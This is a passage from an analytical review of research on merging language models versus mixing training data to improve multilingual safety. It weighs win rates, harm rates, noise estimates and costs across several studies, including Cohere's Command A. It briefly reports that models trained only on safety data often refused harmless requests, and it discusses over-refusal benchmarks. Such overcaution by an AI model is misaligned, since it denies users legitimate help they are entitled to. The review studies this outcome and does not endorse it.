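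Such a model may well be less capable than its win rate suggests. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on Llama 3.1 8B with safety data alone. Its score for open-ended conversation barely changed, from 7.43 to 7.37 out of 10, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 54.5% to 11.8%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many questions. With the same training, Qwen2.5 7B lost almost nothing on MMLU, while Mistral 7B's scores fell sharply on nearly every test. The team also found that models trained only on safety data often refused harmless requests.

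But this doubt applies to the merged models too, since the study judged their general ability by the same win rate. If the win rate measures general ability well, the 15% mix was a poor choice, because a model with far more safety data beat it on both measures. If it doesn't, the merged models' higher win rates are weak evidence that they kept their general ability.

The study also tried only one proportion of safety data between 0% and 100%. Mou and colleagues combined 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones, so the safety share ranged from 50% down to about 17%. In full fine-tuning, more general data preserved more ability but reduced the gain in safety. Because the proportion affects this trade-off, a fair test would compare merging with the full range of mixtures.

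We can roughly estimate that curve from the DPO results. If both scores rose in a straight line between the 15% mix and the safety-only model, a mix with about 35% safety data would match SLERP's harm reduction, with a win rate of around 72%. No mix on that line would reach SLERP's win rate of 78.0%. The real curve may not be straight, but this suggests that a mix with more safety data could easily match SLERP on safety, but would have a harder time matching its win rate.

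The comparison is still useful because developers do train on mixtures like the one with 15% safety data, and they need a model that can do much more than refuse. Anyone using that mixture would want to know that two of the four DPO merges beat it on both safety and general performance. But the result supports only the claim that some merges beat this particular mixture, which is narrower than the paper's claim.

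### Tuning and data

The merged models also had two advantages unrelated to merging itself, and one was more tuning. The team searched over blend ratios for every merging method, which allowed many combinations for the methods with gradient weighting. For the mix, the *Prism* team had tried two learning rates and two values of β for DPO, but nobody searched over the proportion of safety data.

Searching over merge settings takes little compute, which is a real benefit of merging, but picking the best result can inflate the reported scores. The paper mentions no separate validation set, so the settings may have been chosen with the same prompts used for the final results. In that case, some of the top-scoring merge's lead would be due to luck. If ten settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would on average score about 1.5 standard errors too high.

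The merged models' other advantage is data. If the sizes in the *Prism* paper apply here, each merge drew on as much safety data as the mix but twice as much general data. Training a single model on all the data behind a merge, about 8% of it safety data, would remove this difference, but the study reports no such model.

I doubt the extra data explains much of the gain in win rate after DPO. The general-only model had the same extra data and won 70.7% of the time, about the same as the mix's 71.0%. The SLERP and DARE-TIES merges reached 78.0% and 78.5%, higher than either of their source models. The linear merge after SFT also beat both of its source models, by at least six points. This is the best evidence in the study that merging itself helps, since a compromise between two models would normally score between them.

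### Could the differences be noise?

The authors report no error bars and no repeated training runs, so one has to estimate the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ prompts:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a win rate of 71% on the 200 prompts in one language, the standard error is 3.2 points. Six languages give 1,200 comparisons, but these aren't independent, because the languages share the same 200 prompts and a prompt that is hard in French is likely to be hard in Spanish. Treating them as independent would understate the standard error, at 1.3 points. Miller found that allowing for this correlation made the standard error 1.88 times larger on MGSM, a maths test with ten translations of each question. With the same correlation, the standard error for Dolly-200 across six languages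 would be about 2 points.

The difference between two models' scores is noisier than either score, with a standard error of about 2.9 points if we treat the scores as independent. SLERP's 7.0-point lead in win rate is about 2.4 times that. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would probably shrink the error, but we can't do that with only the published averages. So the lead is probably real, though the search over settings may have inflated it.

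The same calculation for safety, with 887 prompts per language, gives a standard error of about one percentage point for the difference in harm rates. SLERP's lead over the mix is also about one percentage point, so it could easily be due to chance. TIES after DPO had a harm rate about 3.3 percentage points lower than the mix, which is much harder to explain by chance.

Results for single languages need more caution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that standard error bars are too narrow on small tests. In its simulations with 100 questions, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. SLERP's 4.5-point lead in French win rate is no larger than the standard error of the difference. The changes in Hindi and English safety, however, are about three times their standard errors, and both appear after SFT as well as after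 DPO.

None of these estimates account for randomness in training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of unsafe requests under one seed and 82% under another. The Cohere models are larger and were trained differently, so they may vary less. But even a small fraction of that nine-point spread would be enough to reverse SLERP's one-point safety lead over the mix.

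## Can single-language models be merged, and do later studies agree that merging wins?

To test language-based merging, Aakanksha and colleagues used SFT to train six models from the base model, each on a 15% mix in a single language, and merged them with TIES. They chose TIES because the order of the models doesn't affect its result. The baseline was again the base model after SFT on the multilingual 15% mix.

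The six-language merge beat the mix by 6.6 points of harm reduction and 3.8 points of win rate. The actual rate of harmful answers fell from 13.6% to about 11.5%. By the rough noise estimates used for SLERP above, the safety gain is about twice its standard error and the win-rate gain is about 1.3 times its standard error. The safety result is therefore more certain than SLERP's, but still not conclusive.

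This comparison is also fairer in one respect. According to the paper, both approaches used the same available data, so the merge did not benefit from extra general examples.

TIES did far better here than in objective-based merging after SFT, where its merge was less safe than the mix. One plausible reason is that each single-language model was trained on both safety and general data. Their task vectors may therefore agree on many of the changes that make a model safer, and TIES keeps changes that agree. The study did not measure that agreement.

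The study reports only averages for these merges, so it doesn't show whether they made the model less safe in English, as all eight objective-based merges did. It also didn't try other merging methods or DPO here.

### Do more languages make merging harder?

A merge of only the English, French and Spanish models did better than the merge of all six, by about 2 points on safety and 6 on win rate. Aakanksha and colleagues saw this as evidence of interference between languages. But they had picked these three because they are more closely related, so the number of languages and their similarity changed together. Merging English, Hindi and Arabic would have helped separate the two explanations.

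The test languages may also have changed. The paper doesn't specify whether the three-language merge was scored on all six languages or only on its own three, which would be an easier test. After SFT, the ordinary 15% mix reduces harm by an average of 58.0% on English, French and Spanish, and 56.1% on all six. Testing on only three languages could account for the 2-point safety gap, but for only about 1.4 points of the 6-point gap in win rate.

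Language merging failed badly in one study of machine translation. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each to translate in one direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. They then merged the four models that translate into English, and separately merged the four that translate from it. The table gives average BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

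| Model | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before fine-tuning | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| One model trained on all four languages | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| TIES merge | 22.1 | 0.3 |
| SCE merge | 22.1 | 3.6 |
| Separate models, each on its own language | 32.6 | 18.2 |

SCE, the best of the four merging methods in both directions, gives each layer its own merging weights and removes conflicting changes. Merging beat joint training when every model wrote English, but it failed when each wrote a different language, with the TIES merge doing worse than the model before any fine-tuning. The English result calls for some caution because the jointly trained model scored just over half as high as the separate models, and Gain and colleagues warn that joint training and merging are not directly comparable.

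The models' output languages mattered more than the number of models merged. Merging just two models, one for English to Hindi and one for Hindi to English, produced a model that scored at most 10.2 BLEU when translating into Hindi, compared with 29.2 for the separate model. The team found that the fine-tuned models used largely the same neurons, but that their upper layers represented the output languages in incompatible ways. Restoring the upper layers from the target-language model improved the translations.

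The six models in the 2024 study also wrote in six different languages, yet merging them worked. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference. The Qwen model could barely translate into the four Indian languages before fine-tuning, and each fine-tuning run used between 5 and 10 million sentence pairs. Aya 23 already supported all six of its languages. If the training-set sizes in the *Prism* paper apply, each single-language model saw only about 6,000 examples, which would probably have changed its weights much less. If so, merging by language is a reasonable way to adjust a model's behaviour in languages it already supports, but a poor way to teach it to write new ones.

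### What merging by language saves

Merging by language is useful in practice because a developer can update one language without retraining the rest. Dmonte, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging*, measured the savings at the software company Qualtrics. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

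The best merges matched joint training on summarisation and commonsense reasoning. On commonsense reasoning, accuracy was 80.0% for the best merge and 79.5% for joint training. On sentiment analysis, the best merge scored 0.724 and joint training 0.750, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of that loss was in English, where the score fell from 0.759 to 0.651 in the TIES merge. The team dropped simple linear merging because it had produced irrelevant output in early trials.

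Merging saved little money on the first round of training, as these costs show:

| Training cost | Joint training | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| First training, public data | $113 | $107 |
| Updating one language, public data | $120 | $32 |
| First training, company data | $1,416 | $1,400 |
| Updating one language, company data | $1,717 | $645 |

The first round finished 35–50% sooner because the single-language models could train at the same time. The large savings came with updates, when only one language needed new training.

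For safety, this suggests that a developer who found too many harmful answers in Hindi could retrain the Hindi model and merge again. The other languages would still need retesting, because when Dmonte and colleagues retrained the English sentiment model on 5,000 more examples, the merged model's scores changed in all five languages, with small gains in most and a slight loss in French. They did not test safety, and they assumed that the 2024 study had established the quality of language-based merging.

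Merging can also add a language to an existing model, if the developer first trains a strong expert in that language. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues at Microsoft did this for Chichewa and Māori in *BYOL* (2026). They trained Google's Gemma 3 further on hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it text that other models had translated or rewritten, and then merged each expert with the standard instruction-tuned Gemma. The four-billion-parameter version's average score on Chichewa benchmarks rose from 36.9 to 50.9. The paper describes merging as a way to keep the original model's safety behaviour, but these benchmarks mainly measure knowledge, reasoning, reading and translation.

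### Does merging by objective win on other models?

A second paper with the main title *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, by Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), compared many more methods, though not across languages. The team used DPO to train five models on data labelled for different combinations of three goals (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), then merged them using twelve existing methods and one of their own. For comparison, they trained single models on data mixtures chosen by rules of thumb, by a reward model's scores, or by a measure of conflict between datasets.

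Their overall score is the average percentage improvement over the starting model on the three goals:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best mixture | 10.16 | 1.53 |
| Weight averaging | 7.39 | 0.04 |
| TIES | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| DARE-TIES | 5.10 | 1.58 |
| TSVM | 13.00 | 2.45 |
| RESM (the team's own method) | 14.97 | 3.36 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is better than mixing data. Their new method beat the best data mixture on both Llama and Mistral. Of the twelve existing methods, three beat it on Llama and three on Mistral, but only TSVM did so on both. TSVM breaks each layer's changes into a few main directions and reduces the overlap between models before combining them. The team did not test SLERP, the 2024 study's preferred method.

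The choice of mixture also mattered a great deal. On Llama, the three mixtures gained 3.85%, 7.68% and 10.16%, so a study that tried only the first would have made merging look much better. One of the five unmerged models, trained on data about helpfulness and harmlessness, gained 9.68%, which beat eight of the twelve merges. The safety-only model posed the same problem for the 2024 comparison.

The harmlessness score averages two tests. Salad-Bench measures how safely a model responds to harmful requests, and OR-Bench measures whether it answers harmless requests that sound risky. On Llama, the TSVM merge raised the OR-Bench score from 27.0 to 67.8, while its Salad-Bench score fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.4. The best mixture scored 50.1 on OR-Bench and 92.1 on Salad-Bench. On Llama, then, merging mainly reduced needless refusals, which the 2024 study did not measure, and did not make the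 model safer against harmful requests. On Mistral, however, eight of the twelve merges beat the best mixture on Salad-Bench.

Shin and Hwang (2026) test multilingual safety more directly in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*. They trained one safety model on 2,000 English examples, and a separate language model for each of Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu on 70,000–80,000 ordinary instructions. They then compared merging the safety model with each language model to training on a mixture of both kinds of data. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that two other AI models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3Guard, labelled unsafe, averaged over the four languages.

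| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma judge | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen judge | Qwen 3 8B, Gemma judge | Qwen 3 8B, Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 38.7 | 26.0 | 42.7 | 25.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 34.9 | 23.0 | 42.5 | 25.7 |
| TIES | 35.5 | 24.4 | 45.2 | 27.2 |
| DARE | 38.0 | 24.6 | 43.8 | 25.1 |
| Layer-wise swapping | 31.4 | 18.7 | 38.1 | 21.5 |
| English safety model alone | 24.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 | 21.6 |

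Task arithmetic adds scaled task vectors to the original model. Layer-wise swapping, the paper's own method, takes each layer from whichever model changed it relatively more, or blends the two versions when the relative changes are close.

On Llama, all three standard merges were safer than mixing on average, according to both judges. On Qwen, both judges found TIES less safe than mixing and the other two merges about as safe. Even on Llama, merging was less safe in some cases. In Korean, for example, the Gemma judge labelled 42.5% of the TIES merge's answers unsafe, compared with 37.1% for mixing.

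The judges agree on the direction of most of these differences but not on the level of harm. For the Llama model trained on mixed data, Gemma labelled 42.6% of the Swahili answers unsafe and Qwen3Guard 12.7%. In a check on 50 prompts per language, Qwen3Guard matched human labels 85.5% of the time on average and Gemma 77.0%. Both did worst in Swahili.

Shin and Hwang's merges had to transfer safety training from English to another language, a harder task than in the 2024 study, which had safety data in every language it tested. Their mixing baseline was at a disadvantage, because safety examples would make up less than 3% of a mixture that used both datasets in full. A merge can give the safety model half the weight no matter how few examples it was trained on. That may be an advantage of merging when safety data is scarce, but a mixture that repeated the safety examples might provide some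 of the same benefit.

In the broadest of these benchmarks, *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), joint training generally did better than merging on the trained skills, while merging better preserved what the original models could already do. The team fine-tuned eight Llama and Gemma models for five skills: following instructions, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. They compared eight merging methods with joint training on all five. They tuned the merges on separate validation tasks, which avoids one of the doubts about the 2024 scores.

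Larger models merged better. The best merges kept about 80% of the specialists' performance on pretrained models with two or three billion parameters, and over 90% on those with eight or nine billion. Merging also worked better on models that had already learned to follow instructions. The 2024 study's base model met both conditions, so it was well suited to merging.

He and colleagues say merging has clear benefits when data is scarce or unbalanced, and give multilingual models as an example. But they cite the 2024 study for that example, so it isn't independent support.

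### How Cohere used merging in Command A

Few major language models rely on merging, but He and colleagues name Cohere's Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model from 2025, as one that does. Separate teams trained expert models in safety, multilingual use, coding and other skills. Cohere merged these experts after supervised fine-tuning, used preference tuning to train new experts from the merged model, and then merged those. This let the teams work independently, each with its own data and training settings.

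Cohere chose linear averaging with weights set by hand after finding no significant improvement from task vectors or SLERP, which had performed best in the 2024 study. The merged model scored only 1.8% lower on average than the expert models. Merging took few resources, but testing each candidate was demanding because the company tracked about 500 measures.

Cohere also combined merging with mixing when it built Command A. Merging some expert models damaged the skills of others, so Cohere added a little data from other areas to each expert's training. The single-language models in the 2024 study were similarly trained on both safety and general data.

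For the multilingual expert, Cohere also merged several models that differed only in their random seeds. This helped slightly after SFT but not after preference tuning. The 2024 study found larger safety gains from merging after DPO, but the models it merged had different skills, so the two results don't conflict.

After merging, Cohere trained Command A further with more SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and found that this final phase did the most to make its answers safe and helpful. Similarly, the 2024 study's SLERP merge became safer when DPO came after merging. Command A's published safety results are for the finished model, so they can't isolate the effect of merging.
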